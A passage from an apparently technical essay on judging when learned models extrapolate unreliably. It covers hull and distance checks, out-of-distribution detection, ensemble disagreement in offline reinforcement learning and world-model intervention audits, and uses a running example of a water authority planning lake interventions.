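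Zhu and Burer's own method did better by adding the outcome to the hull as an extra coordinate. In their illustration, the true function is (x − 1.75)², the records are at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3, and the model is a straight line. A search for the minimum inside the ordinary hull picks x = 1, where the line predicts 0.09 but the true value is 0.56. The extended hull excludes the point (1, 0.09) because the record at x = 1 has a much higher outcome, so the search stops at about x = 1.37, where the line predicts 0.28 and the true value is 0.14. In the full experiments, the method multiplied the median prediction error by 0.06 to 1.02. The choices themselves improved less, with the median distance from the true optimum multiplied by 0.54 to 1.08.

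### Many variables

With many variables, almost every new point is outside the convex hull of the training data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to zero unless the number of records exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 variables, that is roughly 10¹³ records.

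It doesn't help if a few underlying causes generate the data. Balestriero and colleagues show that even points on a single curve need exponentially many records if the curve winds through all the dimensions. Using a network's learned features does not help much either. They randomly picked some of an image network's 512 features and tested whether new photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 10 features, 90% of the new photographs were inside, but this fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

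Such networks classify new photographs well, so a prediction isn't necessarily wrong just because the point lies outside the hull. How far outside it lies may still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

Critics of King and Zeng similarly complained that the hull test is too conservative. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that the test correctly reflects how sparse the data are. In their simulations, the average distance to the nearest match grew with the number of variables and shrank with the number of records. The hull accurately describes the data, but the test doesn't help anyone choose between good and bad proposals when all of them fall outside the hull.

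The other measures also get worse as variables are added. With 1,000 records, the chance that an ordinary new lake falls outside the range of a given variable is 2 in 1,001. If the variables are independent, a range check on ten variables flags 2% of ordinary lakes, and a check on 1,000 variables flags 86%.

Straight-line distance has the opposite problem, because variation in the other variables hides real oddities. Two random lakes described by 1,000 independent standardised variables are typically 44.7 apart, give or take 1. Setting one variable of one lake to five standard deviations above average raises this only to about 45.0, well within the normal variation. With only two variables, the same change raises the typical distance from 2 to 5.3.

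If an input has 1,000 variables, most of them probably have little to do with the outcome, so it seems sensible to measure distance only in the ones that matter. One way to do this is to use the last hidden layer of a trained network, which turns the input into a list of numbers, or features, that are useful for the prediction. A popular score for classifiers is the squared Mahalanobis distance, in these features, from the new input to the nearest class average.

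### What learned features leave out

Li and colleagues object that this score measures whether an input produces features unlike those seen in training, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. An input from a different distribution can still produce features like those seen in training, as with the aeroplane that a cat-dog network labels confidently.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, a task that did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. When it was then shown dogs, its features for them overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

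A low AUROC could mean that the features contain no useful information or that the distance formula uses the features badly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and foreign images, and tested it on held-out images. An ordinary detector doesn't see foreign images in advance. They used features from four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested each network with three sets of foreign images. On the harder sets, even the oracle made many mistakes. Larger networks did better, but error fell slowly as size increased. The largest network they tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5% on the foreign images most similar to ImageNet.

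Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and a curved boundary might separate the images better than its flat one. Still, a detector trained without the foreign images is unlikely to find that boundary.

The distance formula also weakens detection by including features that don't help distinguish foreign images from the training data. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their main directions of variation and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign images to make the selection, and it did not transfer to other foreign sets. For one network, the 32 directions that worked best for one foreign set made detection worse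 on the other two.

Other detectors use the network's uncertainty about the label instead of distance. This confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity, because a familiar photograph that shows several objects gets an uncertain label, while a foreign image can get a confident one. Pictures of striped textures, for example, were indistinguishable from familiar images by this measure. With the most common score of this type, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones, across 14 networks and three sets of foreign images.

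One remedy is to train the network to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most test sets, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. Another remedy, adding an "other" class, worked only when the unfamiliar examples used in training resembled those that came later.

### Why foreign data can look likely

A density model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves and needs no labels, so it seems to avoid these problems. But deep density models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. Li and colleagues recount that several research groups found this in 2018 and 2019.

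Part of the explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be unlike typical samples from it. With 100 independent standard normal variables, nearly every sample lies about 10 units from the centre, and practically none lies within 5. Yet the density is highest at the centre, roughly e⁵⁰ times higher than at a typical sample. A lake that was exactly average in all 100 variables would therefore have a higher density than any real lake.

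Some researchers responded by measuring typicality, which is whether a point belongs to the region where most samples fall. In this example, checking distance from the centre would flag the centre as atypical, since a typical distance is 10 and the centre's is 0. But the result depends on which property they check. The average of the 100 coordinates is close to 0 for typical samples and exactly 0 at the centre, so checking that average would not flag the centre.

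Another part of the explanation is that some deep density models mainly capture how neighbouring pixels relate, and much less what the picture shows, so unfamiliar pictures with similar local patterns can score well. Later methods tried to correct for this. One, described by Diers and Pigorsch, trains separate models for the meaningful content and the background. The difficulty remains with newer image generators. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to restore images after noise is added. It often restored textures accurately although it had never trained on them, and its score failed badly at detecting them, though it did reasonably well on wildlife photographs.

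Even a perfect density model may not be the best detector, because the best way to tell foreign data from familiar data is the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), and the model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar data have a mean of 0, foreign data have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct density of the familiar data achieves an AUROC of 0.86, because it flags very low values as well as high ones, although foreign data rarely take very low values. A badly wrong density, centred far below all the data, flags only high values and achieves 0.92.

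They found the same pattern in real features. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with one that ignores correlations, the density model fitted the familiar images worse but detected foreign ones better. In the two-lakes example, this replacement would give (2, 2) and (2, −2) equal scores. Whether correlations help depends on the direction in which the foreign data lie, which the training data do not show.

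### From photographs to interventions

Some of this criticism matters less to the water authority, which mainly wants to know whether a prediction is wrong, not whether a plan is new. In the dog example, every new input is also an error, because a network whose only labels are aeroplane, cat and truck cannot label a dog correctly. But when a plan for a lake is new, the model may well predict its outcome correctly.

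But merged features, as with the dogs and cats, are at least as serious a problem for interventions. Suppose that all the recorded lakes kept their water level nearly constant. The level would not have helped to predict anything, so the network may have learned to ignore it. A plan to lower the water by a metre would then have the same features as a plan to do nothing, so its feature distance would be zero and the model would predict no effect. A simple range check on the water level would flag the plan. People often intervene on variables that used to stay constant, so it makes sense to measure distance in the raw variables as well as in the features.

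The authority also has some advantages over the user of an image classifier. It knows which variables a plan would change, and it can run the search in advance to see what it proposes. The detector described earlier, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues trained on the end points of searches, relies on such advance searches. It has some of the information that Li and colleagues gave their oracle. However, it learns to recognise what a search produces, including some good proposals. All these scores also describe a plan only at its start, and the lake may pass through unfamiliar states later.

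### Weighting variables by their effect

Researchers who make environmental maps have a practical reply to the problem of irrelevant variables. They keep the raw variables but give more weight to those that affect the prediction. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, call their version the dissimilarity index. After standardising the variables, they compute

DI(x) = minᵢ √(Σⱼ wⱼ² (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²) / d̄

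Here wⱼ is the importance of variable j, which they measure in their tests by how much the model's error grows when they shuffle that variable's values. The divisor d̄ is the average distance between pairs of training points. An index of 0 means the new point matches a training point in every variable with a nonzero weight, and an index above 1 means its distance to the nearest training point is greater than d̄.

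Meyer and Pebesma turn the index into a yes-or-no check using cross-validation, in which they divide the records into groups and predict each group from the others. They compute the index of every training point relative to the points outside its group. The threshold is the largest of these values after excluding outliers, which exceed the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Points below the threshold belong to the "area of applicability", where the average error should be about the same as in cross-validation.

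The choice of cross-validation groups changes the result considerably. In one test, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random groups gave an estimated error of 0.019 and a small area, because nearly every point had a close neighbour in another group. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area. Both estimates were roughly right for their own areas, with true errors of 0.022 and 0.046 respectively. The threshold therefore marks where a particular error estimate stops applying, rather than a fixed boundary between good and bad predictions.

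The method was tested on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which the true value was known everywhere. Each model was trained on 25 to 100 points with 19 climate variables, only six of which affected the outcome. Inside the area, the true error matched the cross-validation error on average, and outside it the error was much larger. In the case examined most closely, the error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside. Weighting raised the correlation between the index and the true error from 0.62 to 0.71, so the unweighted distance already contained most of the information.

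The index was much less informative about differences in error within the area. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error at each location there, the estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error. An authority could use the index to discard the plans least like the training data, but it would probably not help much in choosing among the rest.

The simulations were also favourable to the method. The outcome was an exact function of the climate variables, so most errors came from gaps in the data. In their 2020 preprint, Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship between the index and the error where the variables explain the outcome poorly. The test points were also ordinary map locations, not ones chosen for their high predictions. When a search selects proposals by their predictions, the same index value may go with a larger error.

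A more basic weakness is that the weights come from the model whose errors the index is supposed to reveal. Phosphorus and nitrogen have a correlation of 0.9 in the authority's records, so a model can predict algae almost equally well from either. Suppose the model uses only phosphorus, but nitrogen actually limits the algae. Nitrogen then has a weight of zero, and the index is the same for (2, −2) as for (2, 2). The plan to cut nitrogen looks entirely familiar, although the model wrongly predicts that it will have no effect. The unweighted Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 would have shown that the plan was unusual. If nitrogen really has no effect, though, that large distance would be a false warning and the low weighted index would be correct. The correlated records alone provide little evidence about whether nitrogen has an effect.

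Meyer and Pebesma mention in their preprint that experts could set the weights before anyone trains a model. That would help here, because a lake ecologist who suspected nitrogen would give it a substantial weight. But even a well-chosen weight averages a variable's effect over all conditions, and that effect can change abruptly. In the lake equation, cutting a turbid lake's inflow from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers its concentration by only about 0.12. Cutting it from 0.40 to 0.38, a change one fifth as large, lowers the concentration by about 0.89.

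## Does disagreement between models show where they are wrong?

A weighted distance score depends on a judgement about which variables matter. Comparing several models avoids that judgement. The water authority can train five models instead of one and measure how much their predictions for a plan differ. If the records don't determine the answer, the models may make different predictions.

### How an ensemble works

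An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Its members usually share a design and a set of records, but they start training from different random values and go through the records in different orders. Sometimes each member also gets its own random resample of the records. Training pushes all the members towards the same prediction where records are plentiful, but the random differences persist where there are none, and the predictions tend to spread out. The size of this spread is the ensemble disagreement.

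Disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, such as next summer's weather. A network can estimate the aleatoric kind by predicting a standard deviation σᵢ along with its best guess μᵢ. For N networks whose guesses average μ̄, the total variance is

(1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

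The first term averages the randomness the models predict, and the second measures how much the models disagree. If three models predict 5, 10 and 15, each with σ = 1, the terms are 1 and 16.7.

Large disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong. If two predictions differ by 10, at least one of them is off by 5 or more. Agreement doesn't show that either model is right, because both can make the same error.

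### Errors that all the models share

Suppose the authority trains five models only on clear lakes and uses them to predict how much chlorophyll one of those lakes will contain if its phosphorus inflow rises. The models predict 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 micrograms per litre. The training data include no lake crossing its threshold, but this one does, and the true value is 25. The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.63, so the true value is about 24 standard deviations above their average.

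The average squared error of the five models is 225.4, which is the squared error of their average prediction (15² = 225) plus the variance of their predictions (0.4). Disagreement between the models measures only the variance.

More generally, suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. For N models, the typical sizes are

- spread of the predictions: σ√(1 − ρ)
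- error of their average: σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

When five models have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the spread of their predictions is σ and the error of their average is 0.45σ, so the spread is a cautious estimate of that error. When the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.95, the spread falls to 0.22σ and the error of the average rises to 0.98σ. Training more models barely reduces this error, because it cannot fall below σ√ρ.

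Shared design is one source of this correlation. Suppose each model is a straight line fitted to its own resample of 100 clear lakes, with inflows spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.60 and measurement errors of about 0.05. The lines' predictions have the same standard deviation, about 0.02, at inflows of 0.10 and 0.80, because both are 0.35 from the average inflow of 0.45. Yet, as in the earlier example, a straight line is nearly right at 0.10 and badly wrong at 0.80. More flexible models would disagree more at both ends, but little in the clear-lake records would make them disagree more at the high end, where the threshold is.

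### Penalties and stopping rules

Two reinforcement learning methods from 2020 made ensembles a standard tool for searching with a learned model. Both search for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state to collect as much reward as possible over time. The model predicts the next state and the reward, and the search uses these predictions to improve the policy.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward r̂ for taking action a in state s:

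r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here u estimates the error in the model's prediction of the next state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An error in the next state changes all the rewards that follow. If c is the largest change in future reward per unit of error, and rewards one step later count γ times as much, then λ = γc is large enough to keep a policy's total penalised reward in the model no higher than its total reward in reality, provided that u never underestimates the error. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c can be as large as 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which makes λ 99.

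The proof requires a u that is never too low, and nobody knows how to compute one for a system whose true behaviour is unknown. In practice, Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this version has no guarantee. It also does not measure disagreement between the models. For the three models that predicted 5, 10 and 15, each with σ = 1, u is 1, and would still be 1 if they had predicted 5, 100 and 1,000.

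The penalty helped greatly on some tasks. In one, a simulated robot had to jump while running, and the records showed it learning to run. The penalised method scored 4,017, against 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty and 1,809 for the best run on record. But on a hopping task where half the records came from an expert, it scored 24 on a scale where the expert scores about 100. The method without the penalty scored 56, and simple imitation of the records scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also remarks that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in its data.

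Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement itself, and they use it as a stopping rule. They train four networks that differ only in their starting weights and the order of the records. The score is the largest distance between any two of the predicted next states:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the score exceeds a threshold, the simulated run moves to a halt state with a heavy penalty and stays there. The five chlorophyll predictions differ by at most 2, so a threshold of 3 would let that plan through. Kidambi and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it applies to an ideal detector that passes a state and action only if the model is certain to be accurate there, and four similar networks can't provide that certainty.

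The stopping rule is stricter than the penalty. Yu and colleagues note that a penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, while the stopping rule ends the run. The penalty is still in use, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it for real robots, using epistemic uncertainty as u.

### How well the penalties track error

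Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six such penalties with the true error on two simulated robots. In the first test, they trained models on data from one policy and measured the errors on data from others. In the second, they let a search exploit the models with no penalty at all. They kept the five policies whose reward the model overestimated most, and replayed the predicted states and actions in the real simulator to find the error at each step. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error for five of the penalties:

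| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
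| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The sixth penalty, the total variance, did about as well as the total standard deviation. Four of the six penalties therefore ranked errors fairly well, while the other two were mostly weak even though they used the same ensembles. The four good penalties became clearly less reliable after a search had exploited the model on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but not on the one-legged Hopper. Because the search ran without a penalty, these figures apply to using a penalty to check the search's results afterwards, rather than to guide the search.

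Surprisingly, MOPO's measure did nearly as well as real disagreement, probably because these simulators have almost no randomness. A large predicted standard deviation is therefore in effect a sign that the network fits poorly. In a lake, the predicted standard deviation may be large simply because the weather varies.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties flag the worst errors. For the worst 1% of errors, the ensemble's standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93. Its average precision (roughly the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, averaged over thresholds) was only 0.25. That is far better than the 0.01 expected from guessing, but most of the flagged cases could still be false alarms. For the worst 10% of errors, the AUROC was 0.90 and the average precision was 0.55.

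The same score was worse at finding the states farthest from the training data, with an AUROC of 0.79 for the farthest 10%. Lu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since a distance check would have flagged some distant states where the predictions were accurate. Errors came in spikes during a simulated run rather than growing steadily, and the predictions sometimes recovered afterward.

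Longer runs of 20 steps, with the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty, scored 43% higher than MOPO on average. Using more models did not reliably improve the ranking of errors and in some settings made it worse, as one might expect if the extra models mostly repeat the errors of the first few.

### Testing the effect of an action

Lu and colleagues measured errors in the predicted next state, but a model can predict the next state well and still miss what an action does. Suppose a robot would move at 5.0 metres per second if left alone and at 5.2 after an extra push. A model that predicts 5.0 in both cases is off by only 4% for the speed after the push, but it misses the push's entire effect.

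Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests such effects directly. A latent world model compresses what it observes, often a video image, into a list of features and then predicts how an action will change those features. The audit starts the simulator and the model from the same state and gives both the same actions. A simple readout, fitted in advance on real images, translates features into a quantity that matters for the task, such as speed. The audit has three gates:

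1. Capture. Can the readout recover the current speed from the features of real states that it was not fitted on?
2. Real effect. When the simulator carries out the actions, can the readout detect their effect in the features of the real end states?
3. Propagation. Does the model's own predicted end state show the right effect, compared with predicting no effect and with applying the readout to the real end state?

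A model that fails either of the first two gates gets no verdict on the third, because a wrong answer could come from the readout. This happened often, and in one audit of three TD-MPC2 models, every case stopped at the first or second gate. Before using the procedure on learned models, Vakalis ran it on ten synthetic cases with known properties, and it handled all ten correctly.

The main test used Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each of 96 test environments supplied three starting states and six contrasts between actions. The task was to predict how the actions would change the torso's speed after five steps. The scores below are R² values, where 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means a constant prediction, and negative values mean a prediction worse than a constant one.

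| Task and model | Current state | Real effect | Predicted effect | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 of 3 |

The three LeWorldModel networks contained readable information about the current speed, but their predicted effects were less accurate than predicting no effect. An R² of −3.36 means a squared error more than four times that of a constant prediction. The readout was crude, since it explained at most 20% of the real effects on Cheetah, but it scored above zero on the real end states, so its crudeness alone cannot explain the large negative scores.

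The predicted change in the features pointed in roughly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 means identical directions). But the part that encodes speed was nearly unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A score based on all the features can still be high despite such an error when speed makes up a small part of the total change. For example, if the real change is (10, 1), with speed as the second number, and the model predicts (10, −2), the cosine is 0.96 although the predicted effect on speed has the wrong sign and is twice the right size.

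Some models did not fail severely. Five models of another type, PreJEPA, predicted effects close to zero, which is inaccurate but no worse than predicting no effect. On Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object, only one of the three LeWorldModel runs failed severely, and the other two had learned part of the effect. In all 11 cases, though, the same readout gave a less accurate effect from the model's predicted end state than from the real end state.

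Ordinary measures of fit would not have revealed such problems. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, the error in predicted reward stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. But the reward the models earned fell as their errors about speed and similar quantities grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The largest model had one of the smallest reward errors but the largest error about those quantities, and its planning collapsed. These results are a warning sign, but five related models on one task are too few to establish a general law.

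A model can predict task quantities well and still predict effects badly. LeWorldModel's error on task quantities was less than half of TD-MPC2's, but its type of model failed the effect test badly.

### Where disagreement stops ranking errors

Vakalis then examined disagreement among the five PreJEPA models. When the starting states and actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement ranked the errors with a correlation of 0.678. Under random actions the correlation was 0.027, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.080, so there was no detectable relationship. Another experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved further from what the policy would have produced.

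Disagreement was informative near familiar behaviour and useless for the strangest actions, which is the opposite of what a user needs from an out-of-distribution check. This result comes from one type of model on one task, and Lu and colleagues found that disagreement ranked errors well on data from other policies, so the breakdown is not inevitable. Even the 0.678 concerns errors in the features as a whole, which can reveal little about the effect of an action, as LeWorldModel's results on Cheetah showed. The five PreJEPA models also share one fixed image encoder, so disagreement between them cannot reveal its mistakes.

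A natural repair is to add a distance score that rises where disagreement fails. Vakalis gave equal weight to disagreement and to a distance in the model's features, a relative of the Mahalanobis distance. For PreJEPA this raised the rank correlation with error by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula, unchanged, to two other types of model:

| | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
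| Disagreement and distance | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The losses are small but consistent, and on LeWorldModel the combined score did worse in each of the three runs. This is unsurprising because the formula gives half the weight to distance, a much weaker score. A smaller weight might have helped, but choosing it requires cases whose true error is known, which a user facing a new kind of intervention does not have.

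The evidence covers two simulated control tasks, with one measured quantity in each and five-step predictions. Vakalis surveyed 32 systems from 13 families and found that only one family met all the original criteria for the audit. The experiments do not show that choosing models by this audit leads to better plans.

### Disagreement that fades as the error grows

Many interventions take longer than five steps. For these, a model makes a rollout, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tracked disagreement over 50-step rollouts in world models of the widely used Dreamer type. They trained five models on each of four simulated robot tasks. For each model, an ensemble of five extra networks predicted the next features. A decoder translated the features into body positions, which the researchers could compare with the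 positions the simulator produced for the same actions.

In rollouts from familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low while the error in body position grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error kept growing. Part of that fall may be regression to the mean, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. This does not explain why the error grew as disagreement fell, or why disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states despite the growing error.

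Their explanation is that the model's predictions drift towards regions of its feature space with plenty of training data. Suppose a lake model was trained on few lakes with a concentration of 2.5. If each predicted step moves such a lake a little closer to an ordinary clear one, the rollout soon describes an ordinary clear lake. Five networks' predictions for that lake will agree, but the real lake is still turbid. Berger and colleagues saw this drift in two-dimensional plots of the rollouts and treat it as an observation rather than proof. Vakalis found some similar movement in PreJEPA but could not establish the full pattern.

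The models also systematically overestimated the reward of these drifting rollouts, compared with executing the same actions in the simulator. Trained policies had produced much of the data, so the familiar regions probably contained mostly successful behaviour. A search that relies on these rollouts would therefore find high predicted reward together with low disagreement.

Models that predict physical quantities directly tend to behave differently. In Berger and colleagues' example, rollouts from an unfamiliar start became unstable, and disagreement rose with the error. For a Dreamer-type model, the early steps of a rollout seem more informative than the late ones. A rule like MOReL's, which stops at the first large disagreement, could catch an unfamiliar start that an average over all 50 steps would hide. The rule would not help with rollouts from familiar starts, where disagreement never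 rises.

### Small errors and failed plans

Even a detector that ranked prediction errors perfectly might not identify the plans that will fail. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested planning on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, from the training data to random behaviour with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction errors grew as the setting became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both models examined.

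One possible reason is that errors matter more at some moments than at others. A model can misjudge the agent's position in open space without harm, but a slight misjudgement at the moment of contact sends the block the wrong way. In the lake, an error of 0.02 in the predicted inflow is harmless at 0.50 but can change the outcome near 0.39, where a turbid lake clears.

Changes that a person would consider trivial caused many failures. A different background colour cut the success rate from 51% to 6% for two of the models and from 20% to 10% for a third. Maes and colleagues conclude that planning failures are caused more by unfamiliar inputs than by the size of the prediction error. Their results are a reason to check for unfamiliar inputs even when disagreement between models can be measured.

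A model can also have a small prediction error by attributing an effect to the wrong variable. Resani and Shi built a synthetic system of four objects in a ring, plus three irrelevant variables that correlated with the action in the training data. One of their models had a component that selects the single variable an action affects first. It selected an irrelevant variable in every test case. The same pattern appeared in an easier system with five different random starts. An ensemble varies the random start, so its members would probably all have selected irrelevant variables.

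More data of the same kind would not have corrected them. Correcting them requires interventions or causal assumptions, as Kim (2026) explains in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*.

Resani and Shi add interventions by saving the exact state of a simulator, running it once with an action and once with a reference action such as doing nothing, and training the model on the difference. When they also trained the model on which object responded first, it identified the right one in 99.95% of cases. On Push-T, training on such differences reduced the error in predicted effects by 28% relative to a model that saw the same runs but never compared them, and by 11% on actions drawn more broadly. In another environment, models trained this way from scratch made ordinary predictions that were about 50% less accurate under changed conditions, though fine-tuning an existing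 model avoided this loss of accuracy. The method needs a system whose exact state can be restored, which is impossible for a real lake.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between models is informative to the extent that they would have disagreed if the prediction were wrong. Disagreement among five networks with different starting weights can show that the records fit more than one curve, but it can't reveal a problem that affects all the networks equally, such as a missing variable or a shared encoder.

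Agreement between models can be more informative when they differ in an assumption that affects the extrapolation, rather than only in their random start. In the lake equation, the recycling term climbs steeply near a concentration of n₀, which the earlier examples set to 1. Suppose an ecologist thinks that n₀ could also be 1.5. For clear lakes with inflows up to 0.60, the two versions differ by at most about 0.02, which is hard to detect with measurement errors of 0.05. They still agree at an inflow of 0.10, where both predict about 0.10, but at 0.80 they predict 1.79 and 0.81. Comparing them therefore separates the safe extrapolation from the dangerous one, which comparing the straight lines did not do because their spread was the same at both inflows.

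Climate researchers do something similar when they replay one strategy in several climate models, although those models may share assumptions too. Widening the range of assumptions also makes an ensemble flag more interventions. If it includes every imaginable threshold, its models will disagree about almost every increase in inflow, and nearly all increases will be flagged. Someone who knows lakes has to decide which versions are plausible, and the ensemble will miss any threshold that person did not think of.

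Varying the models' design does not expose an error that comes from the data. If the districts that cut phosphorus also removed fish, a straight line, a neural network and the lake equation could all attribute the effect of removing the fish to the phosphorus cut. They would agree because the districts had funded both measures. Data from a district that cut phosphorus but kept its fish could expose the error, as could a trial in which the authority chose lakes for treatment at random.

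Disagreement can also show which trial would be most useful. A trial at an inflow of 0.10 would not distinguish the two versions of the lake equation. At 0.70, one version predicts a turbid pond at about 1.68 and the other a clear one at about 0.70, so a trial in one small pond could show which is more accurate.

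## What does it mean when predictions diverge under a small perturbation?

A perturbation test requires only one trained model, whereas an ensemble requires several. The water authority runs its model twice, changing something slightly the second time, and measures how far apart the two predictions are. If the model predicts that cutting an inflow to 0.38 will clear a lake but cutting it to 0.40 will not, the authority should hesitate, because it probably cannot control an inflow that precisely.

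### How to run the test

The test involves four choices:

1. What to change. A change in the starting state represents an error in measuring the lake, and a change in the intervention represents an error in carrying out the plan. A small change in the model's parameters represents another fit to the same records.
2. How much to change it. The natural size is that of the real uncertainty, such as 0.05 if measurements are typically off by 0.05. It is worth repeating the test with smaller changes, because some systems amplify tiny differences faster than larger ones.
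3. How long to run the model. The run should cover the period that matters for the decision. However, two predictions stop separating once they are as far apart as any two random states of the system, so the average growth rate falls if the run continues beyond that point.
4. What to compare the result with. A growth rate means little until the authority knows how fast predictions separate for familiar interventions, or how fast nearby states separate in the real system.

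If δ₀ is the initial difference and δ_T is the difference after time T, the growth rate is

λ_T = (1/T) ln(|δ_T| / |δ₀|)

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the difference between two predictions grows. It is positive if the difference has grown and negative if it has shrunk. A difference that doubles in two days gives (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. The Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate as the initial difference approaches zero and the run becomes infinitely long. To estimate it, researchers rescale the difference to its original size after every step, which keeps it from leveling off, and average the growth rate over the steps.

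The exponent λ also determines how long a forecast stays useful. An initial error ε reaches a tolerance Δ after roughly (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε). If λ is 0.5 per day, an error of 0.01 reaches 1 after 9.2 days, and measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only 4.6 days. *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) points out that a forecaster can extend this time by reducing either the initial error or the exponent. Researchers often measure it in units of 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, to compare fast systems with slow ones. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) uses this unit to report how long a model's forecasts stay within a set error.

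### Chaos, thresholds and bad fits

Predictions may diverge because the system is chaotic, because it is close to a tipping point, or because the model behaves erratically where it has no data. The authority should respond differently in each case.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, trajectories that start close together move apart for almost any starting state. A good model's predictions should therefore diverge too, and this divergence is not a reason to reject a particular intervention. It does make the exact state on a distant day impossible to predict, although long-run averages may still be predictable.

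Near a tipping point, the divergence depends much more on where the runs start. In the lake equation with an inflow of 0.53, starting concentrations of 0.96 and 0.98 lie on either side of the unstable balance point. The gap first grows at a rate of about 1 per unit of time, and the lakes end up 0.95 apart. If the lakes start at 0.60 and 0.62 instead, the gap shrinks because both settle in the same clear state. Divergence is a useful warning here because even a nearly correct model could predict the wrong outcome. The authority can look for a plan that keeps the lake farther from the threshold.

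The third cause is the model itself. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* that a surrogate's predictions can become highly erratic away from its training data, because there is no data there to rule out overly sensitive fits. The real lake may respond smoothly to the plan, but the authority has no good prediction of how it will respond.

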